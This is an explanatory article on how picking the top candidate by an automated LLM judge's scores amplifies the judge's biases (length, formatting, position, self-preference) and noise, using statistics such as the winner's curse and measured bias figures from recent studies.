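# How selecting AI models with a slightly biased automated judge enlarges the judge's errors

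## Judges, candidates and selection rules

An automated judge is a model that rates the work of other AI systems in place of a human. It is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from text to follow written instructions. Developers use judges to choose the best answer to a question, the best prompt (the standing instructions that steer a model), the best checkpoint (a copy of a model from partway through its training) or the best finished model. Each option is called a candidate.

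Some of a judge's errors are systematic. For example, it may give slightly higher scores to long answers or to answers that resemble its own. A developer who keeps the top-scoring candidate then selects for these traits as well as for quality, and the winner's score can be wrong by much more than a typical candidate's. How much more depends on how the candidates differ and how the developer picks among them. Scoring again on fresh data with the same judge removes random error but not systematic error.

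### What a judge does, and why developers use one

In pointwise scoring, a judge reads one answer, often with a rubric (a written list of what earns marks), and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, argue that comparing is easier because the detail that separates a right solution from a wrong one stands out when the two are side by side. But a comparison carries less information than a score. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, point out that it doesn't show whether both answers are bad. Judges use scores coarsely, however. When Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100, the model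 used only about 20 distinct values, and roughly two thirds of the pairs compared were tied.

The main argument for automated judges is that they save money and time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that having human experts repeat one of its rounds of judging, which covered 650 questions with 15 pairs of answers each, would cost about $81,981 and take 100 days. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), by Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, compared GPT-4.1 with people who lacked expertise in the subject, measuring how far each one's grades differed from expert grades. The model's average error was 3 percentage points lower on school essays and 1.5 points lower on biology answers, though the biology difference could be chance. The model took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Only three people graded each task,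 so the estimate of human error is imprecise, but the savings are large enough to explain why a team with thousands of answers to grade would use the model.

*Define success criteria and build evaluations*, part of the AI company Anthropic's documentation, also recommends many questions with automatic grading over fewer graded by hand. An earlier version's advice on human grading was "Avoid if possible". According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the video-editing company Descript moved from manual grading to language-model graders but kept periodic human calibration. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, attribute the spread of language-model judges to scale, low cost and agreement with human ratings, but also cite a growing literature questioning whether the scores measure what users think they measure. These doubts matter because evaluation results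 determine whether a system is released or rolled back, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. They add that a judge's verdicts inherit the biases of the model behind them.

### A score in three parts

A simple model covers most of what follows. Write S for the score that a judge gives a candidate, and split it:

S = Q + B + e

Q is true quality, the score the candidate would get under the standard the developer actually cares about, such as careful human judgment or verified correctness. B is systematic bias, the part of the judge's score that departs from Q in the same way each time the judge scores that candidate. The remainder, e, is noise, which varies across judgments and test items and averages out over many of them. Someone has to choose the standard for Q, and that choice determines what counts as bias. For example, if customers want longer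 answers, favoring length is not a bias.

A judge's scores can vary widely at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two judges scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from the judges' own randomness. A single score had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points around its average, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points either way, while the average gap between competing answers was only 0.19 to 0.36 points. If one answer gets a single score of 8 and another gets a single 9, that is therefore weak evidence that the second answer is better. Averaging 50 such scores reduces the margin to about 0.17 points.

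Repeated scoring does not reduce B. The average of many scores approaches Q + B, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong number. Katoch and colleagues criticize leaderboards on these grounds for running more comparisons whenever a result is in doubt. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates noise from bias in a formula for the variance of an average score. The noise terms shrink as data accumulate, but the bias term depends only on how many judges from a fixed panel take part, and it reaches zero when all of them do. This zero is relative to the panel's own average, so a bias common to every judge remains in the score.

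Whether a judge's quirk belongs in B or in e can depend on the set-up. Many judges favour an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. Guan and Du ask their judge twice, with the order swapped, and choose at random if the two verdicts disagree, which turns the position preference into noise. Without such a precaution, the preference can help particular candidates. In the MT-Bench data that Katoch and colleagues reanalysed, the judges tended to favour the second position, and the model claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first.

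The harm B does depends on how evenly it affects the candidates. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer is choosing among three prompts, X, Y and Z, and has averaged away the noise.

| Candidate | True quality Q | Equal bias B | Score S | Unequal bias B | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | +5 | 75 | +1 | 71 |
| Y | 66 | +5 | 71 | +7 | 73 |
| Z | 60 | +5 | 65 | +1 | 61 |

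With an equal bias of 5 points, X still wins, as it should, even though every score is wrong. The unequal bias averages only 3 points, but it makes Y win because Y's advantage over X in bias (6 points) exceeds its deficit in quality (4 points). The same condition determines whether any candidate overtakes a better one. The average of 3 points is the part of the bias that all candidates share. Subtracting it leaves candidate-specific biases of −2, +4 and −2, and only these can change which candidate comes first.

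In pairwise judging the shared part cancels before the judge has answered. The usual description is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses into one strength number per candidate. Extended to allow for a judge's biases, and leaving out the effect of position, it gives the probability that candidate i beats candidate j as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) + (Bᵢ − Bⱼ)]))

with quality and bias on a suitable scale. Only differences enter. An extra 5 points for everybody leaves the formula unchanged, while an extra 5 points for one candidate has exactly the effect of 5 points of real quality.

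Real judges show a nearly uniform shift. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, the average faithfulness score was 0.898 from the judge Mistral-Large-3 and 0.823 from GPT-4o Mini, and the gap of 0.075 persisted across samples. A developer who uses the same judge for every candidate can ignore this gap. But scoring some candidates with Mistral-Large-3 and their rivals with GPT-4o Mini gives the first group an advantage of 0.075, which makes the shift a candidate-specific bias.

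To count as shared, an error must also apply equally to everything in the comparison, including whatever is already in use. Hu and Tang (2026) study systems that test several proposed changes against a current version in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If the current version got its score partly by luck, every challenger's measured gain is too low by the same amount. The challengers' order stays the same, but the best of them may fail to replace a current version that is actually worse. Similarly, if every candidate gets a 5-point bonus but the pass mark stays fixed, the mark is easier to reach.

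Effects common to all candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. Across 5,000 prompts, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 between the judge's scores and reference labels, but the correlation was only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation (74% in the judge's scores, 81% in the labels) was between prompts. The judge's scores reflected which prompts had drawn good answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

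### Rules for choosing

*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) divides a selection procedure into rules for what to sample next, when to stop and which candidate to pick at the end. Selection is adaptive when earlier scores determine what the judge evaluates next, which candidates stay in, or which new ones the developer generates. Procedures differ a good deal in how adaptive they are.

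In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The model produces all the candidates before the judging starts, and each gets the same treatment.

An Elo-style leaderboard, named after the chess rating system, fits the Bradley-Terry model to many pairwise verdicts and ranks candidates by their estimated strength. Arena's *FAQ* describes this method for a public site where people cast the votes. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) has an automated judge compare each candidate with every other, or only a sample of the pairs to save compute. A leaderboard is adaptive if the operator schedules new comparisons where the ranking is least certain, rather than choosing pairs at random or in advance. Katoch and colleagues credit this practice with cutting the number of comparisons Chatbot Arena needed by 54%.

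In a knockout tournament, candidates meet in pairs and the judge's choice advances to the next round, until one remains. A tournament with n candidates takes n − 1 matches, so eight candidates need 7, while comparing every pair would take 28. The format is adaptive because each verdict decides who plays next. One bad verdict can eliminate a strong candidate early, though Guan and Du found this rarely mattered in their tests.

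Bandit methods divide a limited number of judgments unevenly among candidates. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose prompts. After each comparison, the algorithm updates its estimate of which prompt beats which, then compares a promising prompt with an opponent that might still beat it. The early verdicts therefore determine how much evidence each candidate gets. The system also occasionally writes variants of the current leader, so the verdicts also affect which prompts enter the pool.

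A keep-if-better loop proposes a change to a prompt, a program or an agent's tools, scores the new version against the current one on a small test set, and keeps whichever does better. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a model rewrites its own instructions four ways in each round, and every round uses the same test questions. This process is adaptive in the strongest sense because each accepted version is the starting point for the next proposals and carries forward any error that got it accepted.

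### Overstatement, selection loss and the wrong winner

People who say that a judge "picked wrong" may mean any of several things, and the numbers can come apart completely.

Overstatement is the error in the winner's measured score, meaning that score minus the winner's true quality (B + e in the notation above). Bias can cause it, but so can noise alone. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the top estimate is too high on average even when every estimate is unbiased, because a candidate often comes top partly through luck. Hu and Tang apply the idea to gains, subtracting the improvement on questions that the loop never used from the improvement on the test set. An error common to the old and new versions cancels out in a gain but not in a score.

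Selection loss is the true quality of the best available candidate minus that of the one chosen. Statisticians call its average the expected opportunity cost, and bandit researchers call it simple regret. The probability of picking the wrong winner is the chance that the chosen candidate is not the best one, regardless of how much worse it is. Chick and colleagues mention a less strict version that counts any candidate within a set distance of the best as a good selection.

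If two candidates have true quality 80 and 60 and a judge adds 15 points to both, the scores are 95 and 75 and the better candidate wins. Overstatement is 15 points and selection loss is zero. If the judge instead takes 25 points off the better candidate, perhaps for terseness, and scores the other correctly, the scores are 55 and 60 and the worse candidate wins. Overstatement is now zero, but the developer loses 20 points of quality. Even a careful human check of the winner alone would find no error, because its score is accurate.

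A short inequality connects the two. The winner scored at least as high as the truly best candidate, so Q(best) + error(best) ≤ Q(winner) + error(winner), where the error is B + e. Rearranged:

selection loss ≤ error(winner) − error(best)

The first term on the right is the overstatement, and the second is the judge's error on a candidate that the developer may have discarded without examining it further. In the first example both errors are 15, so the loss must be zero. In the second they are 0 and −25, so the loss could be as much as 25.

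Two sets of answers can have the same chance of a wrong pick but very different average losses in quality. Landesberg describes four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and a judge that scores them all equally. A random pick is wrong three times in four and has an average quality of about 0.74, a loss of 0.16 from the best answer. If the three weaker answers each had a quality of 0.89, a random pick would still be wrong three times in four, but the average loss would be less than 0.01.

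Leaderboards with many close rivals look more like the second case. SWE-bench Verified ranks models on software repair by running tests rather than using a judge, so the error comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the 79.2% score shared by its two leaders was 0.9 points too high. When they resampled the tasks, each leader finished first only about 30% of the time, and the third-place model did so 26% of the time. Which of these models finishes first is therefore close to random, but they perform so similarly that picking the wrong one probably makes little difference.

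## Which biases automated judges show, and how large they are

Whether a bias can change the winner depends on its size and on how much the candidates differ in the feature that triggers it. Researchers have mostly measured four biases: towards longer answers, certain formatting, answers in a certain position, and answers from the judge's own model or related models. The sizes of these biases can be compared using the win rate between two equally good answers, where 50% means no bias.

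Measuring a judge's bias requires equally good answers, which are hard to find. Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that picks the longer one 60% of the time may be right. Experimenters avoid this problem by editing answers so that only one feature changes, or by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge.

### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how biased five judges were, then compared nine ways of reducing the bias. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer and a padded version, on average 2.8 times as long, that was meant to add no new facts. Other pairs gave the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. The judges saw each formatting pair in both orders. An unbiased judge should call every pair of either kind a tie.

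The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer (or markdown) answer minus the share for the other one. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 50% plus half the score.

| Judge | Markdown score | Markdown win rate | Length score | Longer answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +0.40 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.24 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | −0.12 | 44% |
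| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.44 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | −0.04 | 48% |

Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. The length scores come from only 50 pairs per judge, so Claude and GPT-4o's slight preference for shorter answers could be due to chance.

Markdown may really be easier to read, in which case favouring it is not a bias. Soumik and a volunteer checked this by choosing between the two versions of 30 answers without knowing the judges' verdicts. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap is wide. The judges' preference also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, but their scores on creative writing were only +0.25 and zero. Headings and lists probably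 do help a technical answer, so some of the bias measured on technical questions may reflect real quality.

Some judges can't discount words that add nothing, but the preference for length doesn't mean that judges ignore content. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the more complete originals at least 88% of the time.

Length and layout vary a good deal between candidates, which makes a judge's bias about either dangerous in selection. Models differ in both by default, and one sentence in a prompt can change either. If two prompts draw equally good content from a model but one also asks for bullet points, that one might win nearly nine in ten comparisons judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

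### How often a bias overturns a correct verdict

Most candidates also differ in quality. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to measure how often a bias outweighs that difference. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a model rewrite each pair so that the worse answer gained a feature, such as length or attractive formatting, and the better one lost it. A stronger model removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, leaving 291 pairs for length and 304 for formatting. To test position bias, the researchers moved the worse answer from second place to first in 500 pairs.

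The error rate is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The last column averages over 12 biases, which also include fake citations, a confident tone and a claim that most people prefer the worse answer.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
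| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | n/a | 11.4% |

Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, did worse overall than any general-purpose model in the test. Skywork is a reward model, a type of judge that gives each answer a single score and is often used to train other models. It reads one answer at a time, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores.

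These percentages come from pairs in which one answer is worse, so an error means that the bias outweighed the difference in quality. They overstate the effect of the biases on the best judges, though, because some verdicts change in either direction whenever the material changes. Over the whole test, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 21 points, with 1,087 correct verdicts becoming wrong and 118 wrong ones becoming correct.

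A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how biased it is. Skywork and another reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, both got about 83% of the unedited pairs right, but the second model's error rate under bias was 23.3%, twice Skywork's.

### Position, and why swapping the order works only there

Position bias is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can show the same two answers in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes did this in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) with 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts. Each answer appears equally often in each position, so quality can't explain why one position wins more. The favoured position won 50.2% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.2% with the small model Qwen 3 8B. Newer models tended to show little bias, but there were exceptions. The figure was 50.4% for Claude Opus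 4.6 but 58.3% for GPT-5.4, both released in early 2026.

Soumik found less position bias by showing judges two identical answers, with a score of at most 0.04 (a 52% win rate). But a judge can easily see that identical answers tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both studies, and when Norman and colleagues tested it on real pairs of answers, the position it favoured won 62.5% of the time. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in an earlier *Judging the Judges*, also found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers, so one figure per judge can't describe it fully.

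The order in which answers appear can determine most of a weaker judge's verdicts. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of freely downloadable models from 2024 and found that swapping the two answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of the Gemma judge's. Random error alone can't produce such rates. If a judge picks answer X with probability p regardless of the order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

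Judging each pair in both orders removes position bias but not length bias. In the Bradley-Terry model, let d be the advantage of answer i over answer j, including quality and any bias towards i itself, and let p now stand for the bonus for coming first. On the model's scale, i has an advantage of d + p when it comes first and d − p when it comes second. The average is d, so the position bonus cancels. The difference in length bias remains in d because the same answer is longer in either order.

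Suppose two answers are equally good, and the judge's bias toward longer answers is worth 0.9 on this scale and its bias toward the first answer 0.4. The longer answer then wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. The average is 70%, close to the 71% it would get from a judge with only the length bias and far from the 50% it would get from a judge with neither. Consistent with this, Soumik found that swapping the order changed the judges' formatting scores by no more than 0.06 and their length scores by no more than 0.16.

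Even when each pair of answers is judged in only one order, position bias helps a particular candidate only if that candidate appears in one position more often than the other, as claude-v1 did in the data that Katoch and colleagues reanalysed.

### Self-preference: separating bias from quality

Early studies of self-preference counted how often a judge picked its own answers, or compared the scores it gave itself with those it gave others. Both figures go up if the judge's model simply writes better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, set out the problem in Bradley-Terry terms. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of its rival, b the judge's bias towards itself, and σ the function that turns an advantage into a probability of winning. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge would pick it with probability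 σ(δ). The bias is the difference between the two:

self-preference = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The second term requires gold labels, trusted verdicts that stand in for true quality. Chen and colleagues used the majority vote of three models unrelated to the ones they were testing. Correcting with gold labels can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, but the gold labels put its true win rate at 54.5%, so if anything it underrated its own answers. Small models had the largest biases. Against the same opponent, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters overstated its own win rate by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

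Gold labels produced by models can contain the models' own errors. Chen and colleagues' labels matched those of human annotators on 74 of 100 test questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reused that data and found high agreement among the three labelling models, but a bias shared by all three would also produce agreement.

Favouritism towards a judge's own model family can also be measured without gold labels, by holding the answer constant and varying the judge. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families assess answers from all four to 194 prompts, for 9,312 judgments in all. No judge scored its own output, so any favouritism was towards another model in its family. A family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. A simpler statistic, a judge's support for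 its own family minus its support for the others, gave 16 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. But across the families that statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers, so it mixes quality with bias.

On average, answers won 55.1% of comparisons when the judge was from the same family as the model that wrote them, and 48.3% when it was not. This 6.8-point bias is modest, though it may be an underestimate because the researchers counted every reversed verdict as a tie. It is still large compared with the differences that leaderboards report. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard with an automated judge, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were smaller.

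*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in newer models. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order and without the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight favoured themselves, by 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

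Moving up one place in a ranking of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.22 places is worth about 17 points of win rate. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of their rivals, but the other judges' rankings imply that they beat just under half. Some of the gap arises because the other judges also favour their own answers, which pushes everyone else's down. If all eight judges were equally biased, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places, or 15 points of win rate.

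In the same study, a raw count of how often judges preferred their own answers was misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above rivals' 99.4% of the time and Qwen 3.8 27B only 18.8% of the time, yet both were biased in their own favour. The other judges also ranked Opus's answers well above most rivals', so its high figure was mostly due to quality. The choice of judge clearly changed the result, but nobody can say whose ranking was closest to the truth without ratings from doctors, which the researchers are still collecting.

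When judges give scores instead of ranks, comparing their scores for the same answer doesn't isolate self-preference, because some judges are stricter than others. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT scored its own answers 16.6% lower than other models scored them, while GPT-4 Turbo scored its own 9.4% higher. These figures mix self-preference with the judge's general strictness, which applies to all candidates alike. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

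Some models favour their own answers when judging, and others appear to do the opposite. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 questions. Answers whose scores were within 0.25 on a 10-point scale were paired as equals, and each model compared its own answers with their equals in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given one both times in 43.4% of pairs, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative result, with 19.3% against 42.2%, or −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine did the opposite and three were near zero. Four of the 20 could barely tell good answers from bad, so their figures mean little. The negative results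 also depend on whether GPT-5 and Gemini were right that the paired answers were equal. If they overrated Claude's answers, an accurate verdict from Claude would look like a bias against itself.

This favouritism seems to come largely from style. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, and found that a related model's words were about twice as probable as an unrelated model's. Controlling for predictability cut the estimated effect of family by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both competitors' answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task that gave the judges no writing style to recognise, and self-preference disappeared.

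Self-preference returned when Chae and colleagues labelled the material as the judge's own or someone else's. Judges raised the scores of whatever carried the "self" label and lowered the rest, even when the labels were false. In the medical study, however, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places, perhaps because a model connects a product name with itself less readily than an explicit label. Hiding the names does little to reduce self-preference when the style is still there.

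A judge can favour a candidate with no obvious connection to it, because the candidate can pick up a style the judge favours from its training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested judges on "student" models trained on answers from a model related to the judge. The paper's score for how far judges favoured these students averaged 19.3% when the model supplying the answers had itself learned from the judge, 8.9% when that model and the judge belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from the same developer's family but different series.

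Self-preference distorts selection most when the candidates come from different models. If one model wrote them all, as in best-of-n sampling, the judge favours each roughly equally, so the bias mostly cancels out. Some bias may remain if certain answers are closer to the judge's own style than others.

### Do recent judges still favour length?

By 2024, length bias was prominent enough that AlpacaEval, which compares each model's answers with a fixed baseline's, changed how it computed its rankings. The length-controlled version fits a statistical model of the judge's preferences that includes the difference in length between the two answers, then removes that term to estimate the win rate at equal length. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this made the ranking harder to manipulate with longer answers and brought it closer to the human votes on Chatbot Arena.

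Norman and colleagues suggest that length bias has since almost disappeared. For all 21 of their judges, including models from early 2026, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. They used only one judging prompt and caution that the result may not hold for other prompts.

All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so the difference in results must lie largely in the tests. Llama 3.3 70B had a length correlation of 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' test, but in Soumik's it gave padded answers a 72% win rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 0.003 and 70%. A correlation across ordinary answers doesn't hold quality fixed, so it can miss a preference for length if the longer answers happen to be slightly worse. Padded pairs hold quality roughly fixed, which makes them better evidence of whether a judge would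 reward empty words. The correlation is more informative about how much length mattered among the MT-Bench answers.

The evidence for the newest models is less direct. In the medical study, whose judges included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain reached 3 places. However, completeness was one of the criteria, and a longer medical answer may well be more complete, so it is unclear how much of the link between length and rank is bias.

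Self-preference has the strongest evidence of any bias in models from the second half of 2026, because the medical study held each answer fixed. The large formatting effects come from judges that Soumik ran in 2025, and later models may behave differently. Length bias varies so much between judges of the same generation that a developer should test a particular judge on padded pairs to learn its bias.

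## The winner's curse when the judge is only noisy

If a judge has no systematic bias, B is zero and each candidate's score is right on average. The winner's score is still too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to win when its noise is positive.

### Why the highest of several fair scores is too high

Suppose two answers are both worth 7 points, and a judge gives each of them a 6 or an 8 with equal probability. The possible pairs of scores are 6 and 6, 6 and 8, 8 and 6, and 8 and 8, all equally likely. The higher score is 8 in three of the four cases, so it averages 7.5, which means that selecting the top scorer overstates its quality by half a point on average.

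The general argument takes one line. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, whose score is correct on average, and the winner's true quality can't exceed the best candidate's:

average S(winner) ≥ average S(best) = Q(best) ≥ average Q(winner)

The overstatement is the gap between the two ends of the line. It disappears only if the best candidate always wins. The first half of the line shows that the winner's average score is at least as high as the best candidate's quality.

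The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Harrison and March (1984) applied the idea to decisions in general in *Decision making and postdecision surprises*, arguing that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, however careful their estimates. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse and proposed a Bayesian remedy. Selection is enough to produce such disappointment, though Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) note in *What causes post-decision disappointment?* that a common explanation had been that people were too optimistic or misrepresented their plans.

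*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) gives a method for inferring a winner's true value. The winner's estimate must be above the runner-up's, so the method treats it as a draw from a normal distribution truncated below the runner-up's estimate. It then finds the true value that would make the observed estimate a typical draw. The correction is small when the runner-up is far behind, because the truncation removes little of the distribution. If the runner-up is close, the winner's true value could be much lower than its estimate.

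Andrews and colleagues tried this correction on JOBSTART, a trial of job training at 13 American sites. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000 in earnings over two years. The actual winner, San Jose, had raised earnings by more than $6,500. When 12 other sites copied its programme, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. San Jose had been so far ahead that correcting for the winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3, so they concluded that the effects really did differ between the two studies. A winner that does badly on a second test may therefore have been lucky the first time, or the second test may have measured something different.

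### How large the overstatement is

If the scores of K equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed noise, the noise in the winner's score is on average a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation. That multiple is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

| Candidates (K) | Expected maximum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
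| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The number grows slowly. Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.74, and adding another 0.74 takes about 100 candidates in total. A common shortcut, √(2 ln K), is accurate only for very large K. For four candidates it gives 1.67.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is deserved. Let h be the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality:

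h = variance of Q / (variance of Q + variance of e)

If quality is also normally distributed, the winner's score is on average K's expected maximum times the spread of scores above the average candidate's. Each candidate's lead is the sum of a quality part and a luck part, and the best guess divides the lead between them in proportion to their variances. A share h of the lead is therefore real and a share 1 − h is luck. This gives the formula that Hu and Tang use:

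overstatement = (1 − h) × spread of scores × expected maximum

As an example, a developer compares 16 prompts on 100 questions. The prompts' true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and h is 9/25, or 0.36. The winner scores 78.9% on average, which is 5 × 1.77 = 8.9 points above the mean. Of this lead, 36% (3.2 points) is real and the rest (5.7 points) is luck, so the winner's true accuracy is about 73.2%.

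The truly best of the 16 prompts is on average 3 × 1.77 = 5.3 points above the mean. The selected prompt is on average 3.2 points above the mean, so the selection loss is 2.1 points. Selecting by a noisy score was still worthwhile, because a prompt picked at random would have been 3.2 points worse on average.

Hu and Tang tested the formula on their self-rewriting models by scoring every version of the instructions on 600 extra questions. They chose winners using some of these questions and checked them on the rest. When they used 16 questions for choosing, the winner's real lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the task and model. The formula's prediction of this share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, and by 3.4 points when they replaced the normal distribution of quality with the observed one, which had a long tail of very bad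 rewrites.

Noise with an unusual distribution can make the curse worse. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves limits that hold for any distribution. For K candidates whose noise is independent and has the same standard deviation, the result implies that the expected maximum can't exceed √((K − 1)/2) standard deviations. This limit is 1.22 for four candidates, not far above the value of 1.03 for normal noise, but 4.95 for 50 candidates, more than twice the value for normal noise. Scores averaged over many questions are usually close to normal, so the table is a reasonable guide for them.

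### More questions and shared questions

Noise in an average score falls with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the noise takes four times as many questions. The next table continues the example with 16 prompts. The last column shows what the overstatement would be if all the prompts were equally good.

| Questions | Noise (points) | Overstatement | Selection loss | Overstatement if all prompts are equal |
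|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

With equal prompts, the overstatement follows the square-root rule exactly. It falls faster with unequal prompts once there are enough questions for quality, rather than noise, to determine which prompt scores highest. Most leaderboards have several nearly equal models at the top, so the square-root rule is safer for planning. Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for leaderboards with tied leaders. They estimated the leader's overstatement on 14 benchmarks at 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was on an instruction-following test with 50 tasks, and the smallest was on one with 988 tasks.

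Running the judge again on the same answers reduces noise less than adding questions does, because it averages out the judge's own randomness but not the luck of which questions are in the test. If each source of noise contributes half the variance, doubling the number of questions would reduce the noise from 4 points to 2.8, the same reduction as running the judge an unlimited number of times.

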